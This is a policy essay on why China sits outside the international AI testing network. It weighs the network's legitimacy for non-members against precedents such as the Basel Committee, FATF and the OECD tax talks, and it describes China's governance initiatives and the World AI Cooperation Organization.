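# AI testing without China: the legitimacy of closed testing regimes and the rise of Chinese-led alternatives

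## What is the AI testing network, and how did China come to be outside it?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of nine countries and the European Union whose public institutes develop shared methods for testing advanced AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025. China, home to several of the world's leading AI developers, has never been a member. Critics argue that a testing group without China looks like one side of a geopolitical contest, above all to governments in the Global South (roughly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). Whether they are right depends partly on who belongs to the Network and whether anyone kept China out.

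The tests cover frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies these models and, in some countries, tests them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the American and British institutes work with companies in their own countries to check whether a model could help with a biological or cyber attack. The British institute planned early on to measure whether language models make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack.

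Test results depend heavily on method. Testers can measure either the best performance they can get from a model or how it behaves in ordinary use, and they adjust their prompts and settings accordingly. Two competent institutes can therefore get different results from the same model, which is the practical case for having a network.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

China took part in the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The invitation to Beijing drew fierce opposition. China sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, the EU and others. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on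 frontier AI safety". The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two safety institutes at the same summit.

Even then, only ten countries backed a separate chair's statement on safety testing, compared with 29 governments that backed the declaration, according to *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, a review of the summits by the policy institute Research ICT Africa.

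Chinese representatives again attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed voluntary safety commitments for companies, and two more Chinese firms, 01.AI and MiniMax, followed in 2025. But the Chinese government did not join the statement of intent that led to the Network. According to Research ICT Africa, the statement's signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

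The US Commerce Department then hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and the American institute served as the Network's first chair. China was not among the ten founding members. DigiChina reports that individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but that China had no formal standing.

The network's founding list differs from the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy signed at Seoul but took no seats of their own, though the EU's seat covers both. Kenya had not signed but became a founding member six months later, so a signature at Seoul was not a condition of entry.

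### Who belongs and what the Network can do

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three are in Asia and one is in Africa, so it is wrong to call the Network a Western club, as people sometimes do. A fairer criticism is that Kenya is the only African member, Latin America has none, and most of the others are rich countries with close ties to Washington. China is not a member. The same ten names appear in the founding list of 2024 and in every official account since, so the Network has not admitted anyone new.

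The Network's leadership and language have changed more than its membership. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, rescinded the previous government's executive order on AI and emphasized opportunity over safety. The American institute's founding director resigned. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, keeping many of its functions. Funding was also in doubt. Singer and colleagues note that $3.8 million of the $11 million the United States had committed to the Network was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the administration had largely dismantled.

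The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a notice dated 9 December, announced that the Network had replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science" and that the United Kingdom had become Network Coordinator. British officials presented this as a return to the members' long-term priorities. The new name was also acceptable to an American administration impatient with talk of safety, although no official account gives that as the reason for the change.

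In February 2026 the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which sets out where the network's members agreed and where they did not. They mostly agreed on good scientific practice, such as deciding what a test is for before running it and reporting enough for others to repeat it. They had not settled the harder questions of how much of a dangerous test to publish and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

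The Network issued its first formal guidance in July, when it met in Seoul alongside another research conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as aimed at third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies and governments. The members plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

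The Network's role is advisory. It shares methods, publishes recommendations and runs joint exercises in which several institutes try out their testing methods. It does not license models, and no company or government has to follow what it publishes. A state loses no legal rights by being outside the Network.

Membership matters because it gives countries a chance to argue over the testing methods while they can still be changed. The network's stated aim is to build "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring advanced AI. If it succeeds, evaluators and regulators in many countries will use these methods by default, including in countries that had no part in writing them.

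### China's counterpart

For most of 2024 it was unclear which Chinese body would have joined the network. Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a national institute to a panel at a Beijing conference that June, where several Chinese participants were receptive to the suggestion. In July the Communist Party's leadership included an AI safety supervision system in its five-year goals. Several groups then seem to have bid for the role. A body in Shanghai launched in July and one in Beijing in September, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. China had still not officially announced an institute when the San Francisco meeting ended.

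The answer came in February 2025, at an event beside the Paris AI Action Summit. The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, presented itself there as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. It is a coalition of existing institutions. DigiChina lists eight:

- Tsinghua University, which supplies the contact address
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
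- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked technical think tank
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under the industry ministry

The new Beijing and Shanghai safety institutes are not on the list. But CnAISDA involves influential people, including Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced its launch and has been its most visible advocate. Yao and Xue have both warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, which suggests the association is more than a diplomatic gesture.

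Still, Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad, and that it does not appear to have a structure for testing frontier models itself. When they wrote in June 2025, they could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and now has more than 100 people. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

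CnAISDA's legal status is also vague. Fu wrote that the association had government support, but outsiders don't seem to know which ministry backs it. This matters for a network of public institutes because a British or Kenyan official would want to know whether an agreement with CnAISDA commits anyone in the Chinese government.

China does have its own testers. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI all run evaluations. Some concern political content that the authorities dislike, and others resemble Western tests, such as checking whether a model will advise on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

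### Refused, uninvited or never asked?

No public document shows that China applied to join the Network, that the members invited it, or that they turned it down. DigiChina looked into this in early 2025 and found only private speculation among observers. They suggested that China's bureaucracy might have been slow to set up an institute, that the organisers might have wanted "like-minded" partners, or that Chinese officials might have held back from announcing an institute for fear of embarrassment if no invitation followed.

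DigiChina judged that the lack of a Chinese institute kept China out, at least partly. That is plausible for November 2024, when it was unclear who would speak for the country, but it cannot be the full explanation, because having an institute has evidently been neither necessary nor sufficient for membership. France became a founding member in November 2024 but announced its institute only in January 2025. India also announced one in January 2025 and is still not a member.

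This explanation also covers only the period before February 2025. Since then China has had a body whose declared purpose is to work with institutes abroad, yet the network's membership has not changed. The reason must now be reluctance among the members, lack of interest in Beijing, or both. The evidence for reluctance is stronger, at least in Washington. By mid-2025 the US government had put BAAI on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face American export restrictions. The Commerce Department keeps that list and also runs the American institute. Members of Congress had also proposed laws to restrict joint AI research with China. This shows that a Chinese application would have met resistance, but not that China ever applied.

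Chinese experts take part in international work on AI risk, some of it with Network members, although their government has no place in the Network. The British institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Three prominent Chinese scientists also helped to oversee the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence, which the British government launched after Bletchley.

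The usual word in this debate, "exclusion", implies more than anyone has documented, so "absence" is safer. The British accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings list the members but don't explain how another state might join, and they don't mention China. Beijing has focused on a new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *专家：中国推动人工智能全球治理迈向体系化新阶段* (2026).

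### Washington and Beijing talk separately

The Network has continued without China. However, Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the United States, the Network's most powerful member, agreed with China at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to launch new talks on AI safety. Former American officials thought the talks were clearly in the national interest because they could give Washington some insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

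China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to a standing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They set the next round for November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

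Testing was supposed to be on the agenda. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is very close to the Network's own work. Chinese expectations were a little different. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary that drew on people close to the Chinese negotiators, proposed starting with a common definition of "major risk" and rules on which incidents to report and how fast. It also proposed giving more countries a say.

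Donald Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the two agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also mentioned tighter limits on China's access to chips, but not model testing.

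No report has confirmed that the planned November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) was still proposing that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

If the two governments start comparing testing methods, they will do so without Kenya, Singapore or any of the Network's other members. Smaller states could then be left out of the most important talks, whichever group they had joined.

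## Can a closed group's tests be legitimate for states that had no say?

Governments outside the Network don't have to obey anything it publishes, but they may have to decide whether to believe it. Suppose the British institute reports that an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test) gives novices real help with cyberattacks. A ministry outside the Network has just built that model into its public services and has no testing team of its own. It would have to decide whether to withdraw the model.

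That depends on how good the test was. The ministry can't judge this for itself, so it has to rely on what it thinks of the testers and how they work. Political theorists discuss this kind of reliance as a question of legitimacy.

### What legitimacy means for a body that makes no rules

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy in their 2006 essay *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. They define ruling as making rules and attaching benefits to compliance or disadvantages to noncompliance. The Network doesn't do that, so the right at issue here is a weaker one, a claim to other people's deference.

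Deferring means accepting something without first checking it. Buchanan and Keohane illustrate "content-independent" reasons with the example of a club. A member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to follow each of them, whether or not it is a good rule. Similarly, the ministry would defer to the British institute if it accepted the finding because of who made it and how. A ministry with capable testers could instead download the model and repeat the test.

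Governments can also use a foreign test without deferring to anyone. People leave a building when a neighbour they dislike shouts "fire", because leaving is easy and staying could be dangerous. Much of what the Network publishes could be useful to outsiders in the same way, whatever they think of its membership. Legitimacy starts to matter when a government has to make a real sacrifice to act on a result it can't check, or when others will penalise it for disagreeing.

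The two senses of legitimacy also call for different evidence. The claim that a testing group without China looks like bloc politics is about what governments believe, so only what they say and do can support it. Whether they would be right has to be settled by argument. Governments might not defer to the Network even if it deserved deference, or they might defer only because they had no alternative.

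Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent is the wrong standard for judging whether an international body is legitimate. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights, so their consent can't make a body legitimate, and requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto. By this reasoning, China's absence doesn't discredit the Network.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, though not of every one. This condition is more awkward for the Network than China's absence, because India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, all democracies, are outside it too. Their absence would become a serious objection if the Network's methods ever came to bind them.

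### Judging one test from outside

Scholars of the European Union have developed more detailed standards for legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work for them. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between the two is competent, accountable, transparent and open to those it affects. These scholars had European citizens in mind, so applying their terms to governments outside a group of testing institutes extends the terms a little, but the same questions apply well.

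The test result has no input legitimacy for the ministry, because its country had no part in the decisions behind the test. Nobody from there helped choose cyberattacks as the thing to measure or decide how much help to a novice is too much.

The ministry can still ask procedural questions, such as whether the institute decided what it was testing before it ran the test, whether it puts British and American models through the same test, whether it publishes the results even when they are embarrassing, and whether the developer got a chance to reply. Outsiders can answer these questions only if testers report their work fully, as the Network's members mostly agree they should. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's contribution to a series by several members, calls for enough information for others to understand a result, trust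 it and use it responsibly.

An accurate testing institute can lose most of its influence with people who doubt its motives, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one in five models of this kind is unsafe, and that a fair tester flags 90% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a 69% chance of being unsafe. Now suppose the ministry still trusts the tester to flag 90% of unsafe models, but suspects that it would also flag half of all safe models from a rival country. If the tester flags a model from that country, the ministry would put the chance that it is unsafe at only 31%.

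As for output, the finding might be true but of little use to the ministry. Withdrawing the model from public services wouldn't stop attackers from downloading it. The ministry may care more about whether the model answers correctly in the country's main languages, which a cyberattack test doesn't measure. But the country's hospitals and banks may soon face more attacks, and a warning about that is useful.

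Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other, so citizens may accept having little say if the policies are good. A fair process won't rescue a bad policy, but a biased or incompetent process casts doubt on everything else, however good the outcome. This matters for the Network because it can offer outsiders very little input. Scharpf thought the EU had to rely mainly on output because it lacked an elected government and a strong common identity, and an international testing body lacks both even more clearly.

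Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, also observed that the EU generally avoided legitimacy problems because its policies rested on broad agreement among governments. The Network has agreement among its ten members, but that does not reassure governments outside it.

Openness can substitute for some of the missing trust. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to someone buying a used car, who reasonably assumes the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it. Outsiders who can't examine an institution's work will likewise discount its claims. With an open-weight model, the ministry could hire others, such as a university abroad, to repeat the tests, provided the British institute had published enough of its method. When an institute tests a closed model before release, nobody outside can repeat the work, so the ministry has to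 take the institute's word.

Buchanan and Keohane add two requirements that bear on the Network. An institution's conduct has to match its professed aims, and it has to deliver benefits that people couldn't get otherwise. If a feasible alternative offered much greater benefits, the institution's claim to support would weaken even if it had done nothing wrong. A much better rival testing body could therefore damage the Network's legitimacy.

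### The case for keeping the group small

The best argument for a closed group is that some of the test material is dangerous to share. To find out whether a model can help with an attack, testers have to draw out its most harmful performance, and a written account of their methods is useful to attackers. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Competitors can also learn from test results which lines of research are promising.

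The British and American institutes also depended, at least when Thurnherr was writing, on developers' willingness to give them access. A developer whose secrets were shared across a large network could stop cooperating. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises the same worry about sensitive data crossing several jurisdictions, even friendly ones.

Small groups are also faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compared three ways the institutes might help write standards for frontier AI. A group of like-minded countries, essentially the signatories at Seoul, rated high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. Adding China lowered responsiveness to medium and raised legitimacy to medium, while expertise stayed high. The global option was the existing AI committee of the international standards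 bodies ISO and IEC, which had 39 participating members in August 2024 and rated high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, made before the Network had met. Fort concedes only that exclusivity might slightly reduce legitimacy, which is milder than the "low" rating suggests. Still, the point about speed is hard to dispute, because international standards typically come up for revision every five years and a test of frontier models can be obsolete much sooner.

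Like-minded countries also find it easier to agree on what they are trying to prevent. Fort expected outsiders to copy the results anyway because of the institutes' reputation, much as companies around the world follow EU rules. Fort called this "the AISI effect", after the abbreviation for AI safety institute.

The final argument is that measurement is a technical matter, like calibrating a thermometer, and doesn't need wide consent. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni explain in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU* that Scharpf defended European institutions partly by arguing that all advanced democracies delegate a good deal to experts, including central banking and technical administration. By the same reasoning, perhaps foreign governments can leave AI testing to experts, as voters leave interest rates to a central bank.

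### Where the case weakens

The argument from secrecy applies to less information than it seems to. Thurnherr sorts information by how risky it would be to share, and considers evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident safe to share with the whole Network by default. The riskiest category includes model weights and, until the model is released, the results of pre-release tests. Thurnherr would not share these with the Network by default, though the British and Americans might share some of them with each other or with a trusted ally. After the model's release, Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share the test results.

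So the most dangerous material wouldn't reach most members, and the standards are harmless enough that outsiders could surely help write them. Secrecy justifies a closed group only for material between these extremes, such as detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to close some meetings, but not to close discussion of methods in general, and the Network already publishes its guidance.

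The comparison with central banks is also imperfect. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates can change the bank's mandate or take the power back. Governments outside the Network never delegated any power to it, so they have none to take back. The Network's experts may still deserve their trust, but that authority would have to come from the quality of the experts' work.

The Network's own guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), also bears on what counts as technical. It advises evaluators to settle first why they are testing, because the purpose "shapes every decision that follows", from the choice of test to the way they score and report it. The Network restricts the document to automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out the interpretation of results. Within those limits, the guidance is largely technical. Checking that an automated grader agrees with human graders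 is not ideological, nor is keeping questions private so that models can't train on them.

But someone has to decide what to measure. A country can spend its testing budget on biological weapons, fraud or bad medical advice in a minority language, and measurement science can't show which matters most. The testing method can also skew this choice. The Network warns that automated scoring favours whatever a machine can easily score, which may not be what the tester cares about.

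Someone also has to decide what counts as a pass. The Network's guidance mentions hiring software, where one business may want to avoid missing strong candidates and another to filter out weak ones. Safety tests involve the same trade-off. A stricter threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also blocks more harmless ones that a poorer country might have put to good use. Thurnherr allows that setting risk thresholds may be a political decision for each jurisdiction. Fort thinks the like-minded group suits safety thresholds because its members share values and an appetite for risk. That may well be true, but a threshold they agree on then partly reflects those values, which outsiders may not share.

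The members also have interests of their own. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced in February 2026 that in the Network it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for gold-standard measurement science. Every government defends its interests in such meetings, and doing so is often compatible with sound measurement. But the statement gives an official in Jakarta or Lagos some reason to examine the next American finding about a Chinese model more carefully.

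This matters more because the guidance could affect people who didn't choose to use it. The Network expects governments and businesses "in the Network and outside of it" to need third-party evaluators. If these evaluators adopt the methods and a large buyer, such as a European health service, then accepts only test reports that follow them, a developer in Nairobi or São Paulo who wants the contract will have to pay for that kind of test. Brazil, unlike Kenya, had no seat when the Network drafted the guidance.

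The guidance is still voluntary. But as Fort notes, voluntary standards become binding when regulators refer to them, and governments outside the group would get no vote on that. Trade law, which favours standards from bodies open to all countries, might offer some protection. Earlier closed groups offer some evidence of how outsiders respond to rules that reach them this way.

### Bank rules that spread without a vote

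Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disturbed international markets. In 1988 the Committee agreed that banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. It had no power over non-members, but according to its own history, virtually every country with active international banks eventually introduced the rule.

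Basel II, the more complicated second version, spread in the same way. The Financial Stability Institute's *2008 FSI Survey on the Implementation of the new capital adequacy framework* (2009) found that 92 jurisdictions without a seat on the Committee had adopted it or planned to. The Committee then had 13 member countries.

Those governments may have followed the Committee's rules because of outside pressure rather than because they thought it had a right to their deference. Jones's *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* draws on studies of eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America and finds strong pressures of reputation and competition. According to an Institute for International Monetary Affairs account of this research, politicians wanted to attract foreign capital, keep good credit ratings and stay on good terms with the International Monetary Fund.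 Many countries adopted the rules even though they fitted badly. Making Finance Work for Africa's *Basel standards and developing countries* describes the rules as costly and an imperfect match for many developing countries' financial sectors, yet 81 jurisdictions reported steps towards at least part of the third version.

Wide adoption is therefore weak evidence of legitimacy, because it shows that outsiders found it expensive to be different. The Basel Committee did consult them. In 1996, supervisors from 140 countries endorsed a report on cross-border banking that it had drawn up with some non-members. But it did not invite China, India, Brazil, Russia, South Korea, Mexico and Australia to join until March 2009, after G20 leaders had called on standard-setting bodies to review their membership. Three months later it extended the offer to the remaining G20 countries, Hong Kong and Singapore.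 It now has members from 28 jurisdictions.

For more than thirty years, the Committee's claim to authority had been that its members knew how to supervise banks. By 2009 a financial crisis in the founding members' own banks had cast doubt on that claim, and the Committee was already repairing its rules. It then shared power, and China got its seat that year, 21 years after the first accord.

### Blacklists and a late invitation to China

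The Group of Seven founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set rules against money laundering. Unlike the Basel Committee, it put direct pressure on non-members. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories and urged its members' banks to take special care when doing business with them. It added eight more the following year. Being listed threatened the livelihood of small financial centres, and governments hurried to pass laws. By October 2006 the list was empty. Russia, one of the original 15, had joined the FATF in 2003.

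The countries on the list complied under threat and had had no say in the standards FATF used to judge them, so it is hard to see input legitimacy in their compliance.

China joined FATF by a gentler route. In October 2004 it helped found a Eurasian group against money laundering with Russia and other former Soviet states, OODA Loop (2005) reported. It committed to FATF's recommendations, and FATF (2005) welcomed it as an observer in February 2005. China passed its first anti-money-laundering law in 2006. FATF made it a full member in June 2007 but said that "much work remains to be done in key areas", according to Reuters' *China joins FATF anti-money laundering body* (2007). FATF already had 31 countries and territories and two regional organisations as members, by the count in Finextra's *James Sassoon to act as president of financial action task force*, so China's entry brought the total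 to 34.

Beijing had practical reasons to join FATF. The trade publication Central Banking expected membership to help Chinese banks expand overseas. For the AI case, it is more interesting that China helped build a regional body, the Eurasian group, before joining FATF. That group applied FATF's standards in its own region and never tried to replace them, so a separate organisation that includes China needn't be a rival. FATF also didn't require perfect compliance before admitting China.

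### Tax talks that moved to the United Nations

The third case, the taxation of multinational companies, went differently. For decades the rules came mainly from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. From 2016 it let other countries take part in its work on tax avoidance on an equal footing, provided they committed to a package that OECD and G20 members had already agreed. More than 100 accepted. But when the group struck a deal on a global minimum tax in October 2021, Kenya and Nigeria were among four participants that refused to endorse it.

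In December 2022 Nigeria, acting for the African Group, took the matter to the UN General Assembly. The resulting resolution committed countries to begin talks on making tax cooperation more inclusive and effective, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–19 November 2025* (2025). It passed without a vote. Countries disagreed openly once they had to decide on a treaty. In November 2023 the Assembly's economic committee, where every UN member has a vote, backed work on a convention by 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions. A year later it approved the terms of reference by 125 to 9, with 46 abstentions. The Assembly adopted each resolution soon after the committee's vote.

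EU governments accounted for much of the shift between those two votes by switching from voting no to abstaining. Six of the nine countries that still voted no in 2024 belong to the AI testing Network: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025.

The others have kept negotiating. At their fifth session, held in New York in August 2026, the African Group defended the draft articles on objectives and principles (Tax Justice Network Africa, *Updates from the Fifth Session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*, 2026). They plan to finish the convention and two protocols by 2027 and then send them to the General Assembly (RegFollower, 2026).

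The Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls the UN process a more equitable forum for traditionally excluded countries. It may be, but it has yet to produce a treaty. Meanwhile, the OECD's work continues. IBFD's *UN tax convention debates intensify over mutual administrative assistance* notes that more than 145 jurisdictions agreed on further measures for the minimum tax in January 2026. Many governments evidently take part in both processes. The second forum has given developing countries some bargaining power, but the two negotiations may produce conflicting rules.

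The OECD's experience also suggests that admitting more participants may not solve the problem. The OECD had far more participants than the Basel Committee ever had, and it still lost control of the agenda. New participants had joined on condition that they accept what others had decided.

### Which of these advantages the Network has

The cases differ in how much market power backed the rules, what the penalty was for ignoring them, whether the group later admitted more members, and whether outsiders had an alternative.

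| Body | Market power | Penalty for outsiders | Widening | Alternative forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Strong, through access to foreign capital | No formal one, but a worse reputation with investors | 2009, to China and other large economies | None of comparable weight |
| FATF | Strong, through access to the main banking centres | Blacklisting from 2000 | Gradual, with China joining in 2007 | None; regional groups applied its standards |
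| OECD tax work | Strong, as home to most large multinationals | Under the minimum tax, other countries can collect what a low-tax country doesn't | From 2016, on terms already set | The UN General Assembly |
| AI testing Network | Considerable but indirect | None | None since its founding in 2024 | A new Chinese-led organisation and UN bodies |

The Network has market power because its members include the United States, home to leading AI developers, and the EU, one of the largest markets for their products. If European regulators or large corporate buyers adopted the Network's methods, developers everywhere would notice, and the methods could spread as the bank rules did. So far nobody has made market access depend on them.

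Even then the pressure would be weaker than in banking, because a country that dislikes the Network's methods can download a Chinese open-weight model, while a country that fell out with the world's main financial centres in the 1990s had no substitute for them. The Network also cannot apply pressure as FATF does, because it has no blacklist and no authority to create one. If its members tried to punish countries for using untested models, they would probably confirm the worst suspicions about the Network.

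That leaves the Network more dependent on outsiders' good opinion than the Basel Committee or FATF was. Like the OECD, it has a competing forum, but governments don't yet have a comparable grievance. The OECD's tax rules affected how much revenue they could collect, whereas the Network's guidance costs an outside government nothing. The easiest response for that government is to use the parts it likes and ignore the rest.

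China joined FATF 18 years after that body's founding, and the Basel Committee took more than 34 years to invite China, so two years without a new member is not long. But during those waits China had no competing organisation of its own to offer other governments. It has since founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and it already has 29 signatories for an organisation on AI.

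## What has China proposed and built instead?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China now offers other governments, does different work from the Network. Its main purpose is to spread AI to countries that have little of it. China raised testing in the proposals that led up to WAICO, but published summaries of the founding agreement don't mention testing.

### Principles without obligations

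Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI) on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). This was two weeks before the Bletchley summit and about a year before the Network first met, so GAIGI was not a response to the Network, though parts of it now read like one.

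The ministry's English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) makes eleven suggestions. China proposed that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. It also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other states' internal affairs. Governments that worry about foreign technology companies may well find this attractive. But a foreign chatbot would also have to obey a country's censorship laws, which helps to explain why human-rights groups distrust the principle.

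China argued that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". On a strict reading, this doesn't describe the Network, which shares testing methods and doesn't obstruct anyone from building a model. The next sentence of the text condemns technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions, which suggests the target was American limits on chip exports. But a Chinese diplomat could easily stretch the phrase about exclusive groups to cover any group that excludes China.

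China also proposed "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for riskier systems. Under the proposal, developers should build AI that others can review, monitor and trace, and that always stays under human control. The text leaves open whether each country would run its own tests or all would share one system, who would do the testing, and what would count as high risk.

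Finally, China wanted developing countries to have more say, and it supported discussions at the United Nations about founding an international institution to govern AI. China sent GAIGI to the UN Secretary-General on 23 October, which made it an official UN document, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). No other government had to sign it or vote on it. GAIGI consists of things China "would like to suggest" and doesn't commit anyone, including China, to anything.

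### An action plan and a proposal on the same day

China became more specific about testing on 26 July 2025, when the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and governance meeting in Shanghai, published a thirteen-point plan. The United States had released its own AI action plan days earlier, as CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* highlighted.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposes a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, along with shared information about threats and plans for emergencies. It also calls on public bodies that use AI in health care, education or transport to assess the technology's safety regularly. For technical standards, the plan relies on existing organisations: the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) and the standards bodies ISO and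 IEC.

In its point on helping developing countries, the plan encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, a regulator in one country accepts a test done in another without repeating it. A developer could then use a test done in Shanghai to sell its model in Jakarta. This would require both countries to trust each other's testers and agree on what a good test is, which the Network's members have been trying to do among themselves.

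This is the Chinese proposal closest to an international testing regime, but it is one item in a list that also includes joint laboratories, training programmes and matchmaking events for the AI industry. The plan doesn't name a country to lead the work or set a date. Like GAIGI, it appeals to "all parties" and doesn't bind any of them.

The plan doesn't mention WAICO either. China proposed the organisation separately that day, in a speech by Premier Li Qiang, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Early coverage presented rule-making as a large part of the new body's work. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a counterweight to the West that would set standards on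 safety, ethics and interoperability, offer training and share open-source models. Training and industrial cooperation have since taken priority over rule-making.

### From white paper to treaty

Progress was slow at first. Xi attended the APEC summit in South Korea that November, according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. By June 2026 China was speeding up preparations for the organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all parties to join on 17 June, at the launch of a white paper on reforming global governance in general. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said China saw the UN as the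 "main channel" for governing AI and rejected "closed and exclusive development models". That wording is broader than GAIGI's, which covered only groups that obstruct others.

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before the 2026 conference opened. The conference then produced the fifteen-point *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone posted in English. It expresses more concern about advanced AI than the two earlier documents do. It warns that frontier AI could threaten the systems behind finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and urges leading companies to develop it prudently and build in safeguards. It also says that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, and that people should be able to trace what the agents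 did.

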